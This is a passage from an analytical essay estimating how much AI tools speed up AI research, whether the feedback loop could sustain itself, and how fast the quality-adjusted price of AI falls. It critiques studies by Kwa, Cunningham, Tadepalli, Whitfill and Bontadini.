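Two weaknesses of the study bias its estimate in opposite directions. The classifier's errors in measuring AI use make AI's effect look smaller than it is. Experiments with developers imply gains of 6 to 16 per cent at the same level of use. But developers also choose when to take up AI. Someone who starts an exciting new project may both contribute more and try new tools, so comparing that person's busy and quiet quarters would overstate AI's effect.

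The data also end just before AI agents came into use. At Anthropic, too, lines of code per engineer did not rise until 2025, so a small effect up to 2024 does not rule out a large one since.

### What eight times as much code is worth

Kwa tries to work out what the eightfold rise at Anthropic implies for research. (He presents the result as his own opinion, with which some of his colleagues disagree.) He treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as reading, thinking and planning experiments. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI doesn't help with the other half, then with an elasticity of substitution of one

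gain in output per researcher = 8^½ = 2.8

One would expect the answer to depend heavily on how well code can substitute for other work, but it hardly does.

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speed of coding per hour (before AI = 1) | Share of time now spent on code | Gain in output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

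With a low elasticity, extra code soon becomes of little use, so people shift their time to other work. AI must then have made coding 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code, and the time this frees is itself a large gain. With a high elasticity, people spend most of their time on code, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same eightfold rise. The near-perfect agreement is partly luck, because the elasticity has almost no net effect when output has risen by a factor of about 7.4.

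The result is much more sensitive to the share of their time researchers used to spend on code, which Kwa sets at half for simplicity. The gain is 2 if that share was a third, and 1.7 if it was a quarter. The eightfold figure also covers everyone who had merged code in the previous twelve months, including people who build products, whose work may have changed more than that of researchers.

Part of the 8-fold rise may also reflect longer code for the same function. Dividing by the 1.83 from METR's trial leaves a 4.4-fold rise, which lowers the gain in the simple model from 2.8 to 2.1. If researchers also spent only a third of their time on code, the gain would be 1.6.

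Some of the new code may do very little for research. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes made the errors a thousand times rarer, but Anthropic had evidently not been willing to pay an engineer for four years to make them, so they were probably worth less than they would have cost by hand. The model accounts for some of this by assuming that code becomes less valuable as there is more of it, but it doesn't account for code that people write because writing it with AI is fun.

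After weighing these problems, Kwa gives a central estimate of about 2.5 and thinks the true figure is probably above 2. A figure near 2 looks at least as plausible, because his own discounts for longer code and for AI's uneven help with difficult code already reduce the gain to about 2 before any allowance for how researchers spent their time. AI's help with work other than coding would raise the estimate. If it made that work 1.3 times as productive, the basic figure of 2.8 would become 3.2.

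### When AI improves the making of AI

Studies of programmers do not show whether any of the code made AI better or cheaper. A more direct approach is to look for improvements that AI has made to the upstream sector.

Anthropic gives each new model the same program, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 its model achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These results can be compared fairly because the models and people all start from the same code. But as Anthropic points out, the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and many engineers have worked on real training code for years.

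Google has published figures for systems it uses. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in 2025, has language models propose changes to a program and keeps those that score best on an automatic test. It found a better way to assign jobs to servers, which recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It also made one operation used in training Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut their training time by 1 per cent.

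Those two numbers imply that the operation took up only about 5 per cent of training time, so eliminating it entirely would have saved no more than that. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls to a third each year. At that pace, a saving of 1 per cent equals about three days of ordinary progress, and it would take about 110 such savings to match a full year. The figures date from 2025, and newer models may produce larger or more frequent savings. Still, these figures are the right kind of measure, because they show the fall in the cost of making AI rather than the speed of one step in the process.

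The evidence on chip design is more contentious. In 2021 a Google team reported in *Nature* that a machine-learning system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. Google used the system to help design its own AI processors. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that older optimisation techniques and commercial software often did as well or better. The Google team replied that the critics had not first trained the system on earlier chips and had given it far less computing power.

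The dispute is largely about whether to compare AI with commercial software or with a person working by hand. If commercial software does the job nearly as well as AI, replacing it with AI adds little to productivity, no matter how badly a person would do the job by hand. A better chip layout also speeds up only one part of the work, as earlier chip-design tools did.

AI has also had some success with whole research projects. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The measure of success was how much they narrowed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent using roughly $18,000 of computing.

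But the agents had 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two researchers. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. AI is well suited to problems with a clear score, because an agent can try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever raises the score. Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models tend to beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging.

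A model's choice of what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour and asked models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

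If half of all decisions were of each kind, the model's suggestion would be better than the human choice about 42 per cent of the time. A researcher who always followed it would do worse on average, and to follow it only when it was better, they would need to know which decisions were about to go wrong. The improvement between models is more convincing than the comparison with people, because Anthropic picked the first set of moments knowing that the human choice had turned out badly.

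### The pace of a whole laboratory

In his talk *AI in Research & Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2026) lists three things that determine AI's effect on a field: the share of research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow progress. His example is a Google system that suggested about ten times as many stable materials as were previously known. Researchers still have to find out which of these candidates are useful.

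AI laboratories have run into the same problem. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas, tools and projects than they can pursue, and that code review has become a bottleneck because people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Claude also reviews code, which relieves the bottleneck only in part. An analysis of past failures of the company's website found that Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them, leaving people to catch the rest.

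According to OpenAI's records, by August 2026 agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, this would be like having about four times as many staff. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning.

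OpenAI also finds that agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July 2026. An AI classifier judged success, and the analysis leaves out tasks whose outcome was unclear. The rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Researchers may hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement, or learn to pick tasks that agents do well, which would exaggerate it.

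In April 2026 Anthropic judged that the overall speed-up was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgment. This is compatible with a large gain per researcher, because research also needs computing for experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula by Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher:

speed of research = (gain per researcher)^0.55 × (growth in computing)^0.45

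With computing unchanged, a gain of 2.5 per researcher speeds up research by a factor of about 1.7, and a gain of 1.6 by a factor of 1.3. Doubling the speed would take a gain of 3.5. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would more than double it, which conflicts with the company's own judgment of the same model a month later. Either the staff overestimated the gain or their work matters less to progress than the formula assumes. (Anthropic has not published its method, so an outsider can't check its figure either.)

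The formula also shows that ordinary growth could easily hide AI's contribution. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, and computing has roughly tripled each year. Together these would raise research input by a factor of 2.4 to 3 a year without any help from AI. A total speed-up of 1.7 over the whole period in which researchers have used AI equals about six months of that growth, so it would be very hard to pick out on a chart of AI progress.

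### Finding the effect of AI in the records

Even complete records showing that the AI laboratories that used more AI went on to improve their models faster would not prove that AI was the reason. Laboratories with the best staff may adopt new tools first, and they would have improved faster anyway. Better models may also lead to more AI use, because a laboratory that has just made a better model has a better tool to use. Successful laboratories also attract money, which they spend on both agents and experiments. OpenAI reports that its researchers ran more experiments each as they used more agents, but that its computing capacity grew a lot at the same time.

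Using adoption from a year earlier rules out the possibility that this year's success caused the adoption, but not the possibility that a laboratory adopted AI early because it had already hired good people or expected larger budgets.

As with chip-design tools, differences in when teams adopt AI would be better evidence if they were unrelated to skill. A laboratory could create such differences by giving a new model to some teams, chosen at random, a few weeks or months before the others. Laboratories already use new models internally before releasing them, and nobody would have to work without AI, the requirement that made METR's trial impractical. The comparison would measure the benefit of a better model over the previous one, which is also what the feedback loop depends on. As of September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues list a randomised trial of this kind of benefit among the data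 they would like to see.

Such a trial needn't be enormous if the effect is large. Suppose that the value of a team's results varies so much from quarter to quarter that its standard deviation equals its average, and that the quarters are independent. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling at the 5 per cent significance level then requires about 16 team-quarters in each group, so a laboratory with 32 teams could run the trial in one quarter. Detecting a 30 per cent gain with the same reliability requires about 175 team-quarters in each group. That would take the same laboratory 11 quarters, and every team would have moved on to newer models long before then.

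The comparison also needs a good measure of productivity. One is how much a team's changes reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given quality, divided by all the resources the team used, including its agents. This is better than counting lines of code or experiments, because AI can raise both counts without improving anything. As with chip companies, the comparison would miss whatever the other teams learned from those with the new model.

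On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted work with Astra, its most capable model, because of concerns about what the model could do in cyberattacks. The restriction was close to a natural experiment because its timing had nothing to do with which research teams were doing well. In the following week, the computing used for reinforcement-learning work on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, while the computing used for other models rose enough to offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

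OpenAI might learn something about the value of a better model by comparing the later results of teams that had relied heavily on Astra with those of teams that hadn't, but it has published only the computing figures. A team that lost Astra as an assistant may also have lost it as a subject of research, and either loss could explain a drop in its results.

All these designs measure what AI adds to research while people are using it. They don't measure whether past use has a lasting effect, which is what matters if the price of AI capital depends on the history of investment. A study could test for this by comparing teams that have the same models and budgets today but adopted AI at different times. Early adopters might do better because they have learned when to trust the tools, or because agents have already built them good tests and infrastructure.

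Teams that adopted agents early might also do worse. If agents have filled their codebase with long programs that nobody has read, every later change takes more work. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the quality of Claude's code, but many thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by May 2026. Early adopters would therefore have more of the worse code to maintain, and a trial lasting only a few weeks would not measure that extra work.

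Better data might not settle where AI's use in its own research will lead. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that experts can interpret the same evidence differently because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works. If Anthropic's index rose from 26 to 60 per cent, some would conclude that full automation was near, while others would expect progress to slow because the remaining 40 per cent was harder. They could still agree in advance on what each view implies for the cost of the next improvement. If the remaining tasks are a bottleneck, each further rise in the index should reduce that cost by less than the one before.

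## Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback probably isn't strong enough to sustain itself yet. They calculate the loop gain by multiplying three numbers, and they have almost no direct evidence on one of them.

Their feedback loop differs a little from the one in the minimal model, where higher productivity made AI cheaper and the same budget bought more of it. In their version, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI gets more research done. Algorithmic efficiency takes the place of upstream productivity. It is the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level of capability. (Upstream productivity is broader, because it also includes improvements in chips and data centres.)

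### Fifteen per cent per point

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The loop gain is then

G = return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per log unit of algorithmic efficiency

A log unit is a 2.7-fold increase. They set the return to research at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have research staff and computing. They set the last number at 6.5 because models trained with 2.7 times as much computing score about 6.5 points higher, and they assume that 2.7-fold better algorithms raise scores by the same amount.

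G therefore reaches one when the middle number is 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the index by 0.065 points. At 15 per cent per point, that adds 1 per cent to research effort, which eventually improves algorithms by another 1 per cent if the return is one. The choice of index doesn't matter, because the points cancel.

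To estimate the actual gain per point, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Early in 2025, the evidence that AI helped engineers at all was inconclusive. If AI has since gone from providing no uplift to the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported, the gain is 9 per cent per point (1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4). Reaching the threshold would have required an uplift of about 12-fold over those 16 points.

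### What a weaker loop still does

The table converts the fourfold uplift, and the smaller uplifts of 1.4 and 2 from METR's survey, into loop gains. These gains come from arithmetic on the inputs above; Cunningham and colleagues do not report them.

| Uplift over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop gain G | Pace of algorithmic progress after two years (no feedback = 1) | Pace in the long run, 1/(1 − G) |
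|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.1% | 0.14 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 4.3% | 0.28 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 8.7% | 0.56 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The calculation treats the whole uplift as additional research effort, holds all three numbers constant, and assumes that outside inputs such as staff and computing keep tripling every year. The two-year column also assumes that doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress. The effect arrives much sooner than in the earlier example with a loop gain of 0.5, because outside inputs in that example grew by only 6.7 per cent a year.

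Even the modest loop gains make costs fall faster. Without feedback, a yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency cuts the computing needed for a given capability by 67 per cent a year. Feedback raises that to 78 per cent with the long-run multiplier of 1.4, and to 92 per cent with 2.3. Neither of these faster declines would be self-sustaining.

### How much progress does research buy?

The figure for algorithmic progress comes from Anson Ho and co-authors, who compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports their finding that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement each year (95 per cent interval: 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold).

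Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates. Hans Gundlach and co-authors estimate that initial training improves 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Parker Whitfill and co-authors estimate a 3.5-fold yearly improvement for the whole process of making a model, and a 2026 article by Ho estimates a tenfold one. The next table shows each rate divided by the same growth in research inputs.

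| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Loop gain with a fourfold uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold (used in the calibration) | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.1 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold (whole process) | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Only the tenfold estimate puts the loop above the threshold, and it is hard to reconcile with the figure of 6.5 points per log unit. At that rate, a tenfold yearly improvement in algorithms would add 15 points a year, and training computing, which has grown 4- to 5-fold a year, would add about another 10. Yet the 16-point gain between the two Claude models took more than a year. The 6.5 figure may be too high, since larger models also tend to be newer and to use better algorithms. Lowering it enough to fit the tenfold estimate brings the loop gain back below 0.8.

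The growth of research inputs is just as uncertain, because it depends on who counts as a researcher. Tadepalli estimates that AI's efficiency improves by 0.92 log units a year and staff at the leading laboratories grows by 0.86, which gives a return of 1.07. If we add computing for experiments to the inputs, the return falls to 0.8. If we instead count research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which grows by only 23 per cent a year, the return rises to 4.4. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains that these counts diverge so much because, in a young field, the narrow count starts from a very low base and so grows much faster than the broad one.

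Dividing one growth rate by another is also a crude method, because it gives the right return only if both rates are steady. Erdil and colleagues tested it on the chess program Stockfish, using the number of test games its developers ran as the research input. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, which implies a return of 2.4. When they fitted the research equation to the full history instead, they got 0.83, about a third as much. If the return for AI were overstated by the same proportion, the loop gain for a fourfold uplift would be about 0.2 instead of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues consider the method reasonable for AI because progress has been steadier there than in chess.

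For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues estimate returns of 1.1 in linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.4 in computer vision, 1.6 in reinforcement learning and 3.5 in programs that solve logic problems. Each estimate uses a single average rate of progress and a count of published authors, so the ranges are wide. For linear programming, the 90 per cent range is 0.25 to 3.1.

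Tadepalli also collects published estimates for AI research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a range of 1 to 4, and Ho and Whitfill find about 1.9 for language models. With a fourfold uplift, any return above 1.8 pushes the loop gain past one. The conclusion that the feedback is too weak therefore needs either a return near one or an uplift well below four. (Double counting, which was a problem with the return for chips, matters less here, because most of the data come from before AI did much of the research.)

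### From uplift to research effort

The uplift is likely worth less than a factor of four, because staff probably overestimated it and people are only one input to research. Applying the exponent of 0.55 from Greenblatt's formula for the speed of research lowers the loop gain from 0.56 to 0.31.

Laboratories also use far more AI than they did in early 2025, so part of the uplift must come from the quantity of AI rather than its quality. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that one more index point is equivalent to having 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the AI. At that rate, the 16-point improvement in models was equivalent to an 11- to 120-fold increase in copies. If Anthropic's computing for AI researchers grew 100-fold, in line with OpenAI's figure for coding agents, between half and two-thirds of the growth in AI labour came from additional computing. That share is an outside input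 rather than part of the loop, and excluding it reduces the loop gain from 0.56 to between 0.2 and 0.3, even before the adjustment for other research inputs.

On the other hand, an average over 16 points may hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, it was 17 per cent per point and the loop gain is already 1.1. This isn't far-fetched, because code output per engineer at Anthropic didn't start to rise until 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues themselves think the gain per point has been increasing. (They also pair a survey about Mythos Preview with the index score of Opus 4.8, a different model.)

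Budgets offer a check that doesn't depend on anybody's opinion of their own productivity. If a point is worth 15 to 30 per cent more copies, then a log unit of algorithmic efficiency is worth one to two log units of AI labour. With a return of one, the loop gain is one to two times the share of the research budget that goes on running AI. At a share of 10 per cent, G would be 0.1 to 0.2. To bring it to one, laboratories would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI, and at the lower figure all of them. (Even this may be generous. Tadepalli describes the same underlying study as finding that it takes 10 to 100 times as much training computing to make a model ten times cheaper to run, which would halve the loop gain.)

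The calibration also leaves out research that makes AI cheaper to run rather than more capable. Lower running costs let more AI researchers run on the same chips, which adds a second feedback loop, though it looks weak so far. METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent.

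### What if AI took over the rest of the work?

Tadepalli asks whether the feedback would eventually sustain itself as AI took over more of research, not whether it does so now. In his model, this requires AI to become cheaper to run and to take over the remaining human tasks, both fast enough. If AI only becomes cheaper, the tasks that only people can do still limit research. The same computing has to cover more work if AI can do more tasks but costs as much as before.

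He expresses each requirement as a return that has to exceed one. The return for running costs is the 1.07 given above. For the automation of tasks, he starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of its growth to software. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates 60 per cent of the remaining work. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, the return for automation is 3.45.

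Running costs are therefore the more likely bottleneck. When Tadepalli varies all the inputs over their plausible ranges, 49 per cent of cases have both returns above one. He warns against reading this figure as a probability.

The estimated return of 3.45 is less reliable than it looks. It assumes that each doubling automates 60 per cent of the remaining work, a figure based on just 15 tasks longer than four hours, none of which took people more than 18.5 hours. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers that share to 30 per cent and the return to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, and real research often has neither.

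His result is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues. Both put the return to research near one, so the loop gain can be well below one today and still be close to one once AI does nearly all of the research.

### Can better thinking replace experiments?

Tadepalli's model includes the computing that runs AI researchers but not the computing they need for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure the extent to which better thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

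If the elasticity of substitution between research computing and researchers is above one, fully automated research leads to explosive progress whenever the return to research exceeds one. If the elasticity is below one, experiments limit progress, and explosive progress would require improvements to get easier to find as algorithms get better. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

The elasticity estimate comes from how laboratories responded to prices. As computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory that can easily substitute computing for employees will buy much more computing per employee. The data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, from 2014 to 2024. Computing per employee rose much faster than the relative price of computing fell, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58.

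The other version of the model counts experiments instead of computing. It assumes that researchers learn mainly from experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing became cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

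The difference is large enough to decide the outcome. Suppose thinking and experiments initially matter equally to a laboratory's research, and AI quadruples the amount of thinking it can do while its experiments stay the same. With an elasticity of 2.58, research effort rises 2.3-fold and the loop gain over 16 index points is 0.34. With an elasticity of zero, neither rises.

The data can't show which version is right, because Whitfill and Wu had no data on research computing. They assumed it was one-third of training computing at every laboratory in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In their model, the number of large experiments depends on the ratio of research computing to training computing, so this assumption keeps the number constant. The study therefore estimates how laboratories adjust the number of experiments from data in which it never changes. Training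 computing also appears on both sides of the regression, as a control and, divided by three, in the dependent variable. This probably helps the regression account for 98 per cent of the variation.

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate for experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio of experiment to training computing changed over time. Even its level in 2024 is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing that year for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. An error of the same proportion in every year would not distort the estimate, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the ratio has been stable.

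The estimate of 2.58 isn't robust either. It falls to 1.5 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently. An estimate below one reverses the conclusion in their model, although they describe these results as qualitatively similar.

Small experiments might relax the computing constraint. If researchers can predict from a run one-thousandth the size how an idea will work at full scale, the same computing allows a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this ability as fixed. An AI that was better than people at such predictions would allow more useful experiments without new chips, but we can't tell from data that end in 2024 whether that will happen.

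### Improvements that need bigger computers

Even an excellent idea may be of little use without more computing power for training. Gundlach and co-authors retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which 2,700-fold came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The other changes gave only a 2.6-fold gain over 11 years, or about 9 per cent a year. If laboratories could count on only those other changes, the return to research would be 0.08 rather than 1, and a fourfold uplift would give a loop gain of 0.05.

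Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which

capability = (algorithmic efficiency or training computing, whichever is smaller) × training computing

If training computing is 100, raising algorithmic efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it further, to 1,000 or a million, adds nothing. The feedback stops because better algorithms no longer produce a more capable AI to do the next round of research. If the laboratory then doubles its training computing, the ceiling on capability rises fourfold, and algorithmic improvements that previously added nothing start to raise capability.

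In such a world, the supply of chips and electricity would determine how fast AI improved, however good it became at research. Local opposition is one obstacle to that supply. Cunningham and colleagues note that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

However, laboratories may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were looking for them. They expected to have far more computing each year and had little reason to improve small training runs. If computing stopped growing, they might turn to methods that make better use of what they have, as university researchers already do. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues think that rapid acceleration on fixed computing remains possible. The historical record can't settle this, because it covers only a period when computing was growing, and the test for self-sustaining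 acceleration holds computing fixed.

### What the laboratories could publish

The most obvious gap is that no laboratory publishes the share of its research budget spent on running AI researchers, which is almost the only figure needed for the budget calculation above. Cunningham and colleagues also want data on staff and experiment spending over time, and a price index for research inputs, since wages rise while computing gets cheaper. For algorithmic progress, they ask for the amount of computing used to train models released since 2024 and for efficiency measurements at several scales, which would show how much of the progress depends on ever larger training runs.

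A laboratory could also measure the loop gain without a capability index. It could run the randomised trial suggested earlier on two models trained with the same amount of computing, one using last year's algorithms and the other this year's. Suppose this year's algorithms are twice as efficient, and teams with the newer model get 20 per cent more research done than teams with the older one, given the same staff and computing. The loop gain is then the return to research times ln 1.2 ÷ ln 2, or 0.26 if the return is one. With that return, the newer model would have to double the teams' research for the loop gain to reach the threshold of one.

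A laboratory could test whether experiments are the bottleneck by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. As a cheap substitute, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

Doubling the number of researchers is too small a change to be informative, because managers can't judge progress finely enough to tell the possible results apart. If researchers and computing matter equally at the start, doubling the researchers would multiply research effort by 1.33 with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, by 1.41 with an elasticity of one, and by 1.47 with an elasticity of 2.58. With ten times the researchers, the multiples would be 1.8, 3.2 and 4.6. Managers would find that change harder to imagine, but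 the differences are big enough for a rough guess to be useful.

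## Is the price of AI capital falling faster?

If AI raises productivity in its own production at a growing pace, the price of AI capital should fall at an increasing rate. Outsiders should be able to see this because AI laboratories publish their prices, even though they keep most of their research records private. Estimates of how fast the price falls range from 7 per cent a year to 900-fold a year, and much of the disagreement comes from tracking different prices.

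### Four prices

Companies charge for language models by the token, a chunk of text about three-quarters of a word long. The table shows how four prices changed from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to the end of 2024. The token prices come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, as do the data on chip sales and performance combined in the last row. The task is an invented example.

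| | March 2023 | End of 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million tokens from OpenAI's standard model | $37.50 | $4.38 | −88% |
| A million tokens from the cheapest model that matches GPT-4 on hard science questions | $37.50 | $0.12 | −99.7% |
| One task, if the newer standard model uses 10,000 tokens instead of 1,000 | 3.75 cents | 4.38 cents | +17% |
| A unit of computing performance in newly sold AI chips (start = 100) | 100 | 71 | −29% |

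A firm that always buys the latest version pays the first price in the table, and a firm whose needs haven't changed since 2023 can pay the second. The third, the price of a finished task, can rise while the first falls, because newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too. The fourth is the price of the laboratories' main input. In the two-sector framework, the price of AI capital is for a constant level of quality, so the second price is the closest match, or the third if the quality of the finished task stays the same.

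Even the price of a token is an average, because companies charge more for output than for input, and much less for cached input, which the model has recently processed and stored. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding tasks at the list prices of the Chinese model Kimi K3. At low thinking effort, output accounts for less than 4 per cent of the tokens but 54 per cent of the cost, while cached input accounts for 90 per cent of the tokens and 27 per cent of the cost. These shares imply that an output token costs about five times as much as a fresh input token, and a cached one about a tenth as much.

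Suppose a company that charged the full input rate for cached text introduces that discount. The coding task becomes 71 per cent cheaper, but an index that averages the posted input and output prices doesn't change.

Failed attempts also cost money. On one of the tasks, an agent given only the original bug report succeeded 47 per cent of the time with low thinking effort and 99 per cent with high effort. Low effort would therefore be cheaper per completed task only if each attempt cost less than half as much as a high-effort one.

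### The capability-adjusted index

Bontadini and colleagues try to hold quality constant by dividing each model's token price by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their preliminary draft covers 21 releases from five companies between March 2023 and March 2026. They use the average of each model's input and output prices at launch and express the quality-adjusted price relative to GPT-4. They then fit a trend line to 19 of the releases, giving 13 full weight and six expensive launches a weight of one quarter each.

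The unadjusted price falls by 24.5 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from a 46 per cent fall to a 6 per cent rise. The adjusted price falls by 38.5 per cent a year, with an interval from a 56 per cent fall to a 14 per cent fall.

Dividing price by the score is a mistake, because the scale has no natural zero. Epoch set the scale by giving GPT-5 a score of 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 130, and could have chosen other numbers. Celsius has no natural zero either, which is why 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. GPT-4 scores 125.8 in Epoch's table, so GPT-5's score is 1.19 times as high. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the order of the models and the gaps between them would stay the same, but GPT-5's score would be 1.94 times GPT-4's. The adjusted price of GPT-5 would then drop from 11.2 to 6.9 per cent of GPT-4's.

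The draft's figures also don't match Epoch's scale. Dividing its unadjusted index by its adjusted one gives the score it used for each model, relative to GPT-4.

| | Unadjusted index | Adjusted index as printed | Implied score relative to GPT-4 | Adjusted index with Epoch's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 14.8 | 1.35 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5 | 13.3 | 7.6 | 1.75 | 11.2 |

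If GPT-5 scores 150, a ratio of 1.75 puts GPT-4 at about 86, which is 40 points below Epoch's figure. It also puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 116, although the draft itself gives 130. With Epoch's scores, the adjusted price would fall by about 30 per cent a year instead of 38.5. Haskel also gives 30 per cent in his summary of the paper, but he doesn't explain the difference from the draft. (The corrected figure still depends on the arbitrary zero.)

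Some release dates look wrong too. The draft dates GPT-4o about a month too early and GPT-5 to January 2026, though OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Correcting these two dates barely changes the trend. Re-estimating the trends from the draft's own index values and weights shows that the choice of models matters far more.

| Releases included | Unadjusted price, change per year | Adjusted price, change per year |
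|---|---|---|
| All 19 | −24.5% | −38.5% |
| All except GPT-4 | −12% | −29% |
| All except GPT-5.4 Pro | −31% | −44% |
| Only GPT-4o and later (15) | +12% | −6% |

Without GPT-4, the first and one of the most expensive models, the adjusted trend's 95 per cent interval includes zero, although Bontadini and colleagues describe the trend as robust to leaving out single observations. They also count GPT-5.4 Pro fully as a mainstream model but exclude GPT-5.2 Pro as a specialist product. Leaving out both makes the decline faster.

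The last row of the table is the most relevant to whether the decline sped up. A straight trend line has only one slope, so it can't show acceleration. Bontadini and colleagues nevertheless see the decline accelerating from about April 2024, which they give as the launch date of GPT-4o. Their optimistic projection, a fall of 57.8 per cent a year, is supposed to continue that acceleration, but they calculated it by multiplying the overall trend by 1.5.

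In their data, most of the fall came earlier. The average token price dropped from $45 for GPT-4 to $10 for GPT-4o, and half of the 14 later models in the trend cost more than $10. From GPT-4o onwards, the adjusted price fell by only 6 per cent a year, with an interval from a 46 per cent fall to a 63 per cent rise. That interval is too wide to establish a slowdown, but the index does not support a speed-up.

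### Why the estimates differ so much

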